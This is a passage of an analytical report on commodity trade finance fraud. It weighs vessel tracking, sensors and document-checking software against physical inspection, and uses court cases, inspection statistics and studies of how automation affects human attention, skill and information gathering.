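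A Singapore case shows what vessel tracking can add. On 28 February 2020, a tanker began unloading about $43 million of gasoil in Singapore for Hin Leong. On 3 March, Hin Leong asked United Overseas Bank for a letter of credit to buy that cargo, and the bank issued it the next day. Tracking data could have shown that the tanker had already reached the terminal, which was a good reason to ask who had the oil. The bank won $39 million from the shipowner, Maersk, for delivering the oil without the bills of lading. The court accepted that actively monitoring cargoes is not a primary function of bank officers. But the bank had to arrest another Maersk ship to secure its claim and did not get a judgment until 2024.

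Position data does not identify the cargo or its owner. Crews can also switch off the transmitter or broadcast a false position, although a gap in the signal is a warning sign.

Satellite images can be used to check some goods stored on land. Many large oil tanks have a roof that floats on the liquid, and the shadow inside the rim shows how full the tank is. Software can also estimate the volume of an open heap of coal or ore. But the tank would look the same if it held water, and an image of an ore heap does not show its iron content. Satellite images also cannot show goods stored indoors, such as aluminium in a warehouse.

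### The case for continuous evidence

The best argument for digital checks is that occasional visits leave long gaps. If someone steals the ingots at a random time and a surveyor comes once a month, the lender will learn of the theft about 15 days later on average. With visits every six months, it will take about three months. A camera and a scale at the warehouse door could alert the lender the same night. Eric Chen, whom Basquill interviewed, notes that devices can warn owners when someone tampers with goods, and that lenders can track containers by GPS.

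Continuous measurement can also expose tricks that fool a visiting inspector, such as the pumping of oil between tanks in the salad oil fraud. Gauges in every tank would have shown the level falling in one as it rose in the next. If the system sends each reading straight to the lender, the warehouse can't rewrite the records later. After installation, each extra reading costs almost nothing.

This is a strong case against relying on a visit every six months, but a weaker one for having no visits, because a sensor measures a proxy for what the lender wants to know. A weight sensor will give the same reading if someone replaces the aluminium on it with an equal weight of steel. A tag may stay on the pallet after the metal has gone. A tank gauge measures only the height of the liquid, and at Bayonne much of the liquid was water.

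Air freight has a similar problem. Thome (2026) reports in *Cargo Screening Alone Cannot Solve Undeclared Dangerous Goods Risk* that, according to the airline association IATA, some 80% of the dangerous-goods incidents reported to it in the first half of 2025 involved undeclared or hidden goods. Regulators have been discussing whether airport security screening could be a main defence against such goods. IATA objects that screening systems are designed mainly to detect explosives and other security threats, which leaves out many other dangerous goods.

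Who controls the equipment also matters. The owner's son controlled the terminal that held the seven tanks at Hin Leong, so automatic gauges there might only have delivered false readings faster. A record that nobody can alter is still wrong if the original reading was false. Sensors also cannot show whether another bank has lent against the same metal.

### American cotton

American farm warehouses combine electronic receipts with physical inspection on a large scale. Under a 1916 federal law, warehouse operators can get a licence from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Those that do must have a minimum net worth, post a bond and accept unannounced examinations.

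The cotton trade depends on electronic receipts, one for each bale. USDA's *United States Warehouse Act 2019 Annual Report* (2020) counts 17.48 million of them in fiscal 2019. Pozez's *A Roadmap to Better Understanding the Issuance and Transfer* (2016) traces the system to cooperative agreements within the industry. USDA's *WA-401 Licensing Agreement for Cotton Warehouse Operators* requires the firm that runs a register to be a "disinterested third party", so a warehouse cannot keep the official record of its own receipts.

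Federal examiners then compare the stock in the building with everything the warehouse owes to depositors and receipt holders. Nobody made that comparison at Qingdao. For goods such as cotton bales, the examiners identify individual units, so a warehouse can't easily substitute one bale for another.

USDA's *United States Warehouse Act Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* (2026) and *United States Warehouse Act Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025) give the most recent results. They cover all licensed warehouses, including those for grain and peanuts.

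| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 1,495 | 1,341 |
| Examinations that found something to correct | 325 (22%) | 350 (26%) |
| Items to correct | 498 | 509 |
| Cost of the whole programme | $4.17 million | $3.63 million |

About a quarter of the 2025 examinations found a problem, even though the warehouses were licensed and bonded and knew that an examiner could arrive on any day. The problems could range from missing grain to a failure to display a price list, and USDA does not separate them. In fiscal 2019 the examinations led to one suspension and no forced loss of a licence, which suggests that serious problems are uncommon. The rise from 22% to 26% could mean that warehouses got worse, or that examiners with less time concentrated on those they suspected of problems.

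The reports also can't show how much fraud the examinations prevent, because they include no comparable group of unexamined warehouses. They are, however, a rare source of cost figures. Dividing the 2025 programme cost, including licensing and overheads, by the number of examinations gives about $2,700 each, or $3,000 before a year-end accounting adjustment. A private survey in an Asian port could cost far more, but even ten times as much would be less than 0.1% of the value of the aluminium.

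The protection is limited because warehouses without a federal licence can use the same electronic registers, and in 2019 only about half of commercial cotton storage was federally licensed. A lender holding a valid electronic receipt should therefore check whether federal examiners visit that warehouse. Also, 427 of the 1,341 examinations in fiscal 2019 used a modified procedure at individual sites, mainly for large operators where a coordinated count was impractical. Unless examiners count the sites at the same time, an operator could in principle move grain between them, much as Allied moved its oil.

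### Screening bookings and opening containers

The World Shipping Council's Cargo Safety Program combines software with inspection to find dangerous goods that shippers have not declared properly, because these goods can set a ship on fire. The council, which represents container lines, says that lines with more than 75% of the world's container capacity had joined when the program launched in 2025.

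Software from the National Cargo Bureau, an inspection organisation, scans booking data for suspicious words and trade patterns. Carriers can then review the suspicious bookings and select some containers for physical inspection (Schuler, 2026, *One in Ten Inspected Cargo Units Found With Safety Deficiencies*). The programme sets common standards for the inspections, and the results help carriers judge later risks.

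*Containership Fire Breaks Out Every 17 Days* (Schuler, 2026) describes one case in which the software flagged a shipment of "hand tools" that turned out to contain tools powered by lithium-ion batteries. The council says the system has stopped thousands of potentially dangerous shipments. That number would be easier to judge if the council also published how many bookings the software flagged, how many containers inspectors then opened and how many of those were misdeclared.

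Other inspection figures do not fill the gap. Seven governments inspected 93,079 cargo units in 2025 and found deficiencies in 10.36% of them. *Hidden cargo risks* (Pecci, 2026) gives failure rates above 55% in the National Cargo Bureau's inspections, and almost 70% for dangerous goods imported into the United States. Pecci works for the bureau, which sells the screening software, but the higher rates may still be accurate. Inspectors who concentrate on risky cargo will find more problems than those who open ordinary containers, and the two sets of inspections may also define failure differently.

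Most of these failures probably don't involve false descriptions of the cargo. BIFA (2025), the British freight forwarders' association, reported that problems with warning placards, container markings and stowage made up 90% of the discrepancies in government inspections. The 10% rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many financed containers hold the wrong goods.

The programme would not protect the aluminium lender directly, because it screens for fire risk and a container of slag is unlikely to burn. A lender could still copy the method by screening every deal with software, opening some of the containers and recording what was inside. The council says its software improves with every container it screens, but only the records from opened containers would show whether the descriptions were true. BIFA says the programme's success will depend partly on whether shipping lines are willing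 to share information, and banks may be no keener to share theirs.

### Which visits a digital check can replace

There seems to be no published trial in trade finance that compares digital monitoring with visits to the same goods. The table is therefore a judgement based on what each check measures and on the assumption that the borrower does not control the equipment.

| Goods | Digital check that could replace some visits | What still needs a person |
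|---|---|---|
| Cotton bales, vehicles and other individually numbered goods | An electronic register and scans on entry and exit | Unannounced counts to match the goods with the register |
| Oil in tanks | Automatic gauges in every connected tank | Testing the gauges and sampling the liquid |
| Ore or coal in open heaps | Satellite or drone measurements of volume | Sampling the material and confirming who owns it |
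| Metal in a shared warehouse | Cameras and scales that detect removals | The first count, lot checks, assays and the warehouse's acknowledgement |
| Goods in sealed containers | Ship tracking and electronic seals | Watching the packing, or opening some containers |
| Parts moving between established trading partners | Delivery data from an independent firm that holds the parts | Occasional counts |

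Digital checks are best at replacing repeat visits made only to see whether anything has moved. They can keep a good first inspection up to date, but if the containers held slag when the contractor sealed them, an intact seal shows only that the contents haven't changed.

Erik Wanberg of the finance company Taulia told Basquill that stored metals and other static commodities need specialised controls, especially in deals between trading companies. He contrasted them with components on their way to a factory, which are held by a third party and have data showing their movement. The factory will also notice quickly if a part it needs does not arrive, whereas metal that traders buy and sell without moving may have no user waiting for it.

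Some checks never required a visit, such as confirming an invoice with the buyer or searching a registry for an earlier loan. A lender can do either from a desk for every deal. But if it records these checks as "verification of the goods", its files will wrongly suggest that someone looked at the aluminium.

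## Why institutions accept machine-certified documents

A lender often has good financial reasons not to send a surveyor. Software makes it cheaper to check documents but not to visit a warehouse, and the lender that would pay for the visit may not be the one that would lose the money.

### What an inspection is worth

In an illustrative example, a bank lends against a $10 million lot of metal. There is a 0.1% chance that the documents describe the metal falsely, and if they do, the bank loses 80% of the lot's value. An inspection costs $5,000 and has a 90% chance of exposing the problem before the bank pays. On average it saves:

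$10,000,000 × 0.1% × 80% × 90% = $7,200

The bank should therefore order the inspection if it bears the whole loss. If an insurer bears nine-tenths of the loss, the inspection saves the bank only $720 on average, which is less than the bank pays for it.

| Who bears the loss | Average saving from the inspection | Saving minus the $5,000 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, with no insurance | $7,200 | $2,200 |
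| Bank, when an insurer bears nine-tenths | $720 | –$4,280 |
| Insurer, for its nine-tenths | $6,480 | $1,480 |

The insurer would gain if it paid for the inspection itself. But an insurer that covers a bank's whole portfolio may not know that this lot exists.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 0.1% chance of false documents, and nobody has measured the real rate. Without insurance, inspection pays for itself if the chance is above about 0.07%. If nine-tenths of the lot's value is insured, that threshold is ten times higher. Inspection is harder to justify for small lots. At a 0.1% chance, an uninsured lot has to be worth about $7 million for inspection to be worth the fee. The example understates the value of inspection by leaving out borrowers who stay honest because they expect a surveyor, and overstates it by leaving out the cost of delay.

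A manager at the bank may have less reason to inspect than the bank does. If the bank finances 100 such lots a year, dropping inspections saves it $500,000 in annual fees. There is about a 61% chance that none of the 500 lots it finances over five years has false documents, in which case the manager who cut the inspections would appear to have made a good decision.

### Time, fees and staff

A bank has five banking days to examine documents. In that time, a surveyor would have to reach the port, get access to the goods and perhaps wait for laboratory results. Even a report of defective goods might not justify refusing payment, because a discrepancy has to be in the documents the credit requires. A bank that wants an inspection should arrange it before issuing the credit, or require a certificate from an inspector it trusts.

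Banks can also be in a hurry when they issue a letter of credit. United Overseas Bank (UOB) took only a day to issue the letter of credit for Hin Leong's gasoil, and Penningtons notes that the trader had asked for urgent treatment.

Trade paperwork takes a lot of time. According to the explanatory notes to Britain's *Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023*, one trade finance transaction typically involves 20 entities and 10 to 20 paper documents, totalling more than 100 pages. Trade bankers often say that more than half of first presentations contain a discrepancy, although that figure comes from old industry surveys. Each discrepancy means more correspondence with the seller and perhaps a request that the buyer waive it. Software that shortens this work saves money on nearly every deal, far more often than inspection, which saves money only when it finds something wrong.

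The bank's income from each deal is also small. If it earns a margin of 1% a year on the $10 million for 90 days, it makes about $25,000 before staff costs, and a $5,000 inspection would take a fifth of that.

Many document examiners are close to retirement. Michael Salerno of the First National Bank of Omaha told Atkins that banks have "no way to backfill them". Graduates tend to prefer jobs with clients and travel, and some large banks have moved most of their trade operations to cheaper countries. These are the impressions of bankers and software vendors, and Atkins gives no count of examiners. Most banks deny that they plan to replace existing staff.

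A shortage of examiners explains why banks want software, but not why they would inspect fewer goods, since examiners don't inspect goods themselves. The connection is indirect, through examiners who sometimes notice an odd detail and start asking questions. Software could give them more time for this. But if banks use it to expand without hiring, as Salerno plans to, each employee will handle more deals, and outside checks per deal could fall without anyone deciding to cut them.

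### What the courts protect

Under the rules for letters of credit, banks deal with documents and not with goods, so a bank that pays against complying documents can generally claim the money from its customer even if the cargo is worthless.

The bank also has little right to refuse payment. HFW's *Brave new world* explains that English law recognises one exception, for a seller who knowingly presents documents containing material false statements. If a surveyor finds slag in the containers after the bank has issued the credit, the bank still has to show that the seller knew the documents were false.

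Singapore's courts have made it somewhat easier for banks to refuse payment. Standard Chartered and OCBC, a Singapore bank, refused to pay the oil trader Winson for cargoes that Hin Leong had supposedly bought, because no oil had been shipped. Winson had prepared its letters of indemnity from copies of bills of lading that turned out to be forged, as the Singapore Court of Appeal (2024) recounts. Winson had heard a claim that the oil was never loaded, but asked for payment without investigating. The High Court found this reckless enough to count as fraud, and Winson lost its appeal in August 2024, according to Global Trade Review's *Commodity trader loses appeal in Singapore LC fraud case*. A bank that investigates before paying has a better chance of keeping its money.

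Suing after payment is less reliable. Trade Treasury Payments' *Singapore Court rejects US$19 million deceit claim over letter of credit* describes a circular oil trade that the Swiss bank BCP financed. The bank sued the seller over a letter of indemnity, but in July 2025 the Court of Appeal found that the letter contained no false representation.

A bank that holds a bill of lading can also sue a carrier that delivered the cargo without collecting the bill. From 2022, some courts seemed ready to weaken this protection for banks that had shown little interest in the cargo. In the Singapore High Court's *The "STI Orchard"* (2022), OCBC claimed $13.6 million for gasoil delivered to Hin Leong. The bank's standard form called for bills made out to OCBC, but it had agreed to Hin Leong's request to be named instead. It also had notice that Hin Leong intended to blend the gasoil into a different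 product. The court thought it arguable that OCBC had never relied on the bills as security, and sent the case to trial without deciding the point.

In 2023, England's Court of Appeal upheld a finding that UniCredit would have let the carrier Euronav unload without the bill of lading anyway, so Euronav's breach had not caused the bank's loss. UniCredit failed to recover nearly $25 million.

The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Winson Oil Trading Pte Ltd v United Overseas Bank Ltd* (2025) removed much of the pressure these cases might have put on banks to pay more attention to cargoes. The tanker had unloaded its gasoil before UOB issued the letter of credit. On the day of issue, the bank's staff pulled a tracking report for money-laundering checks. It showed the ship at a Singapore terminal on the days it unloaded, but the trial judge found it understandable that the staff had missed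 the significance of this. UOB didn't ask what had happened to the cargo until Hin Leong collapsed. The trial judge did not hold this against the bank, because lenders call on security when they need it.

On appeal, the judges held that UOB's reasons for acquiring the bills were "completely irrelevant" to its rights. They added that the bank had in fact looked to the bills as security, and they upheld the award against the carrier, Maersk. Global Trade Review's *Maersk loses appeal in US$39mn Hin Leong misdelivery case* quotes a Singapore lawyer who expects only "truly exceptional facts" to defeat a bank on this point now. In January 2026 the same court held that a lender that returns the bills to the borrower normally keeps its right to sue for wrongful release of the cargo, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore Court of Appeal rules against bill of lading holder*.

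The defence that defeated UniCredit is still available, because the carrier dropped it before the UOB appeal. But it gives a bank a reason to control its bills of lading, not to inspect the goods. Asking about the cargo can even hurt a bank's case, because what the bank learns can be used to challenge its claim. In another dispute from 2022, a Singapore judge sent Standard Chartered's claim to trial partly because the bank knew, when it issued its letter of credit, that the carrier had already delivered the oil.

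UOB could recover its money because the gasoil was real and Maersk had issued the bills. If Hin Leong had forged the bills, the bank would have had no such claim against the carrier. The courts therefore protect a careless lender much better when a carrier makes a mistake than when a borrower forges documents.

### What a "reliable system" must do

Laws on digital trade give electronic documents the same legal effect as paper ones, on certain conditions. Under section 2 of Britain's *Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023*, the parties must use a "reliable system" that does five things:

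- It distinguishes the document from any copies.
- It protects the document against unauthorised changes.
- It prevents more than one person from controlling the document at a time, counting people who act jointly as one.
- It lets whoever controls the document prove it.
- It ends the previous holder's control when the document changes hands.

The Act also lists seven factors that may count in judging whether a system is reliable: the system's rules, its measures to keep the data intact, its access controls, the security of its hardware and software, independent audits, assessments by a supervisory body, and any relevant industry standards.

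Many countries base such laws on a model from UNCITRAL (2017), the United Nations commission on trade law. The model likewise requires a reliable method of establishing who has exclusive control of the record, and it does not change the underlying law on transferable documents.

All of these requirements concern the record. An electronic bill of lading for 10,000 tonnes of aluminium can satisfy them even if the trader has filled the 400 containers with slag. The independent auditor examines the system and has no reason to visit the port. The Act only replaces possession of a piece of paper, so this is not a flaw in it. But a loan officer who sees "reliable system, independently audited" in a file may feel less need to check the metal.

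Even the standard for the record is fairly loose. Soon after the Act passed, the law firm Watson Farley & Williams noted that there was no regulator and no consensus on what "reliable" meant. The trade finance industry association ITFA believes the Act set no higher standard than before, and adds that banks had already rigorously checked many existing systems.

### When someone else bears the loss

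Trade Finance Global estimates that roughly 15% of trade is insured. A trade credit policy pays the seller or its lender if the buyer fails to pay. Bhinder argues in *Synthetic Trade Finance* (2020) that banks treat these policies almost as guarantees, while insurers concentrate on the buyer's credit and are too far from the trade to notice problems with it. Each can assume that the other has checked the deal. In Global Trade Review's *The risks, rewards and misconceptions around credit insurance*, he similarly suspects that lenders check transactions poorly because they believe the insurer has taken the risk.

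Selling the loan to investors further separates the parties involved. Greensill, a finance company that collapsed in 2021, packaged invoices for investment funds and relied heavily on credit insurance. According to *Greensill*, published by the Berne Union, an association of credit insurers, the fund manager in such a structure is entitled to the payout but has limited access to the policy. The insurer appears to know little about how the fund presents the insurance to investors.

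The insurance often covers less than lenders think. As the Berne Union explains, it covers a buyer's failure to pay a valid invoice, and an invented invoice is not valid. In the inspection example, if the insurer refused every claim involving false documents, the bank would bear the whole loss and the inspection would again save it $7,200. The inspection would be worth its $5,000 fee only if the bank expected the insurer to refuse at least about two-thirds of such claims.

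Insurers have been contesting claims, especially over chains of trades. Global Trade Review's *After the storm* (2026) gives the example of soybeans travelling from Brazil to China. While the ship is at sea, several traders buy the cargo and immediately resell it, giving the next buyer 90 days to pay. None of them wants the soybeans, but each can borrow against what the next trader owes and use the money in the meantime. When several smaller traders failed during the pandemic, others claimed on their insurance. Many insurers replied that they had meant to cover traders who took physical control of goods, and some said the trader had not shown any connection to a genuine shipment. The disputes spread to at least six countries.

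Some insurers also became more selective. Clyde & Co's *Trade credit market to polarise* (2023) attributed this to commodity frauds and trading company failures, and predicted that some underwriters would keep withdrawing from the market.

A lender that fears a refused claim has a strong reason to check the trade, but it may not need to check the goods. Bhinder told Global Trade Review that even a trader in a chain needs "actual or constructive possession" of the cargo, and constructive possession usually means holding a document that gives control of it. Lenders could respond to the disputes by collecting more bills of lading and running them through the same software. The disputes will encourage physical inspection only if insurers ask for it in the policy.

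Lenders can also rely on one another. Suppose 20 banks have each lent $10 million against a trader's oil, and measuring all the tanks at once costs $50,000. At the odds in the inspection example, measuring would save the banks $144,000 in total but only $7,200 each, so no bank would pay for it alone. Several may assume another bank has already measured the tanks. Bhinder adds that documents look more trustworthy once they have passed through a famous bank or trading house, even if nobody asks how that firm got them.

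### Keeping customers, and keeping quiet

A large trader can take its business elsewhere. Hin Leong had more than 20 banks, and at least two accommodated it. OCBC departed from its standard form, and UOB extended a loan on 8 April 2020. The next day, without explanation, Hin Leong withdrew the sales contracts it had assigned to cover the repayment. Five days later it announced that it was insolvent.

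The judgments do not record that either bank feared losing the customer, and nobody seems to have measured how often lenders drop a check for that reason. Still, banks have a commercial reason to give way to the trader. A bank that insists on a survey annoys its client, while a competitor that skips it wins business now and may never suffer a loss. Even honest traders have reasons to object to an inspection, which can delay a ship and expose their positions in the market.

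A bank that finds something suspicious about a borrower has little to gain from telling other lenders. If they stop lending, the borrower may fail before the first bank gets its money back. If the bank instead says nothing and does not renew its loan, the borrower may repay it with another lender's money. A warning that turns out to be wrong could also lead to a lawsuit, and the law often restricts what a bank may disclose about a report it has made to the authorities. Intesa reported Radiant World to the police, which is more than many banks might have done, but its warning did not reach Mizuho.

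This makes outside checks less valuable to lenders as a group, since each has to pay to find out what another may already know. Singapore has tried to reduce the problem with COSMIC, a platform launched in 2024 that gives banks legal protection when they share information about customers who show signs of financial crime. Intesa and Mizuho were not among the six banks that joined at the start.

### Who pays the inspector

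Sellers often hire the inspector whose certificate the bank relies on. An experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, measured how much a similar arrangement can distort reports and how much changing it can reduce the distortion.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of 473 industrial plants, done with the state regulator. Each plant normally chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

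The researchers put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to those of the engineers.

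Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air. The engineers measured the same plants and found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5% of all readings. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

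Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Corruption could be harder to prevent in trade finance, because a trader with $10 million at stake can offer a surveyor far more than $900. But a second surveyor can recount bundles of metal more reliably than an engineer can re-measure last week's emissions.

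Lenders or insurers could try something similar by pooling their inspection fees, assigning surveyors at random and sending a second surveyor to one lot in five. In the inspection example, this would raise the average cost from $5,000 to $6,000 a lot, which is still less than the $7,200 an uninsured bank would save. Even without a pool, a lender can check whether a certificate cost less than the survey it describes. If it did, the surveyor may not have done the work.

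### Which pressures can sustain inspection

Banks that inspect can lose customers to banks that don't, and no bank can change this alone. If supervisors require every bank to inspect, careful banks lose customers only to funds outside the supervisors' reach. In September 2021, Britain's two main financial supervisors wrote to the heads of trade finance firms after a series of failures, asking them to assess credit and fraud risks better. Singapore's supervisor has criticised inconsistent site visits, but the country's code for commodity lending still sets no minimum frequency for them. Letters like the British one are weak support for inspection unless the supervisor also asks how many visits took place.

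Losses get attention faster. HFW believes that regular physical inspections, or in some cases any inspection at all, could have prevented many recent frauds or exposed them much earlier. But a lender can respond to a loss by leaving the business rather than inspecting more, as the Dutch bank ABN AMRO did with commodity finance in 2020. Other lenders don't reliably learn from the loss either. The first sales in the Access World nickel fraud were in March 2015, nine months after the Qingdao fraud became public.

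Of these pressures, a lender's own exposure to loss is probably the only one strong enough to keep inspections going without outside help, and only for some loans. It should work best for large, uninsured loans against stored goods, where one lender bears most of the loss and can arrange a visit before paying. For smaller lots, insured invoices and stock that many banks finance together, the inspection fee is often more than any one lender would save. Inspections in these cases are likely to last only if an insurer requires them or a supervisor sets a minimum frequency.

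## What happens to human checking when a machine checks first

Even a bank with good financial reasons to inspect goods depends on its staff to notice which deals need a visit. Software that checks the documents first could change how staff work in three ways. They may pay less attention, as when an examiner only skims the aluminium documents because the software has passed them. They may also lose skill, so that after a few years of skimming, an examiner may fail to recognise an odd bill of lading even when looking hard. Finally, the bank may lose information if it stops keeping notes on the warehouse and its manager because the software has no field for them.

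These problems need different remedies. A bank can restore attention fairly quickly, for example by having staff examine some documents before they see the software's result. Staff need practice to rebuild their skill. Lost information may be impossible to recover, since nobody can now record what a visitor would have seen in a warehouse two years ago.

### Looking less carefully

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how the quality of automated advice affects people's effort. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview for a job that required maths. The applicants' details came from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how good each applicant was at maths.

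Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI. He told those with an AI how accurate it was, and paid recruiters a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the main results come from the other 32.

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent longer on each application, opened more of the applicant's details and followed the AI's advice less often. They were also more accurate on average than recruiters with the 85% AI. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but not when Dell’Acqua simply counted right and wrong decisions.

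Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI. With the perfect AI, they did worse than less experienced recruiters because they sometimes overruled it.

Both imperfect AIs in the recruiter experiment improved accuracy on average, but people often overstate the result. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a popular book's claim that recruiters with good AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. The experiment is a poor argument against using software, but it suggests that people may contribute less as the software gets better.

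Dell'Acqua also offers a simple model of why this might happen. A person can accept the AI's answer or put in effort and get the right one. Suppose a recruiter thinks the effort is worthwhile only if it removes at least a 10% chance of error. If the AI is 85% sure about an applicant, the recruiter checks and gets the answer right. If a better AI is 92% sure, the recruiter accepts its answer and is wrong 8% of the time.

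The model assumes that people who try to find a problem always do, which overstates how reliable document examiners are. The assumption fits physical inspection better, because someone who opens a container of slag will rarely mistake it for aluminium.

Fraud is also rare, which makes it harder to stay alert. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If one cargo in a thousand is false, an examiner who handles 1,000 deals a year will see about one false cargo in that time and may well miss it. On all the other deals, the software's pass will seem reliable, whether or not the software can detect a false cargo.

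### When a pass justifies fewer inspections

A bank can sensibly check less after a machine has checked. In the earlier inspection example, the documents have a 0.1% chance of describing the metal falsely, and a $5,000 inspection saves an uninsured bank $7,200 on average. If software catches half of all false descriptions, the chance that a lot it passes is falsely described falls to about 0.05%. Inspecting that lot then saves an average of only $3,600, which is less than the inspection costs, so the bank should stop paying for it.

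But suppose the software only establishes that the documents agree and are authentic, and the frauds involve genuine documents for the wrong goods. The chance of a false description among the lots it passes is still 0.1%, and an inspection still saves an average of $7,200. The bank loses an average of $2,200 a lot by dropping inspections.

An alert, diligent loan officer could make this mistake just by misunderstanding what the software checks, so telling that officer to pay more attention would not help.

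### Losing the skill

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study. That study concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI at four Polish clinics in roughly the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. Once introduced, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

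The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Something else may have caused the fall, because the study was not randomised. The clinics performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked more quickly. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors took. They also note that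 the clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could mean those clinics had an unusually good first period.

With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the second period, which was still lower than their rate without AI in the first period. The doctors might have lost skill, with the AI making up for about half of the loss. But the patients in the second period might also have had fewer adenomas to find.

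It is also doubtful that the doctors lost skill rather than attention. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades, and they still did nearly half their examinations without AI. The researchers suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

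In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may usefully redirect their attention when a machine takes over part of a task. For example, they might spend less time looking for growths and more time making sure the camera reaches every part of the bowel. The letter recommends regular practice with the AI switched off, and measuring performance separately with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

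Two other studies found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
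| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the result does not rule out a moderate loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of removing the AI.

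Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients at one centre over three years. The detection rate did not decline in the half of the examination units that had no AI. Three years is a more realistic period for losing a skill than three months, though this study was not randomised either. Together, the colonoscopy studies leave it uncertain whether a few months of AI use harms experienced people's skill.

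Nobody seems to have made even this before-and-after comparison for document examiners. Ports could lose surveying skill in a different way. If banks in a port order ten surveys a year instead of a hundred, an experienced metals surveyor may move to other work, and a bank that later has doubts about a warehouse will have trouble finding a replacement.

### Information that lenders stop collecting

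Mortgage lenders can learn things that a borrower's credit score doesn't show. The borrower may be about to lose a job, or the appraiser may have inflated the value of the house. Economists call this soft information because an outsider can't easily verify it. It costs money to collect, since someone has to interview the borrower or study the file.

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examined American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) issued between 1997 and 2006, when lenders were selling a growing share of these loans to investors. Lenders had good reason to check for an inflated appraisal if they kept the loan, but little reason if they planned to sell it, because investors would see only the recorded numbers and pay the same price either way.

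Lenders do seem to have stopped asking, judging by the interest rates they charged. In 1997, the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained only 3% of the variation in rates, but by 2006 they explained almost 50%. Lenders were increasingly charging the same rate to borrowers who matched on those two measures.

Rajan and colleagues then built a statistical model from loans made between 1997 and 2000 and used it to predict defaults on later loans. It predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as lenders sold more loans. The model did worst on borrowers with low credit scores, large loans relative to the house's value, or little documentation, for whom soft information would have been most useful. When the researchers tested the method on loans from 1999 and 2000, before the growth in sales, its errors averaged about zero.

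Falling house prices also caused defaults, but about half of the prediction error remained after accounting for price changes. Lost information is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because default models have also failed when lenders sold hardly any mortgages to private investors.

These lenders had a reason to stop collecting information because they sold the loans, not because they automated the checks. The published version, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), puts more emphasis on lenders choosing loans that looked good on the characteristics investors could see, even when other signs were bad. A trade lender might do something similar if it rewards staff for deals that pass the software checks but not for visiting warehouses.

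Suppose 1,000 traders apply for loans with flawless documents, and 10 of them don't have the metal. The lender visits all the warehouses, catches 8 of the 10 and lends to the other 992 traders. In its records, about 0.2% of loans with flawless documents will have had no metal behind them. A model trained on these records will treat flawless documents as very safe. If the lender then relies on the model and stops the visits, the rate rises to 1%, five times what the model predicts. The documents look the same as before, so the lender may not notice until traders start to default.

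This example is hypothetical, but the order of events matters because a lender can't use its past losses to show that visits are unnecessary if the visits helped keep those losses low.

### Less reading, more cancers found

The strongest evidence that people can safely do less checking comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

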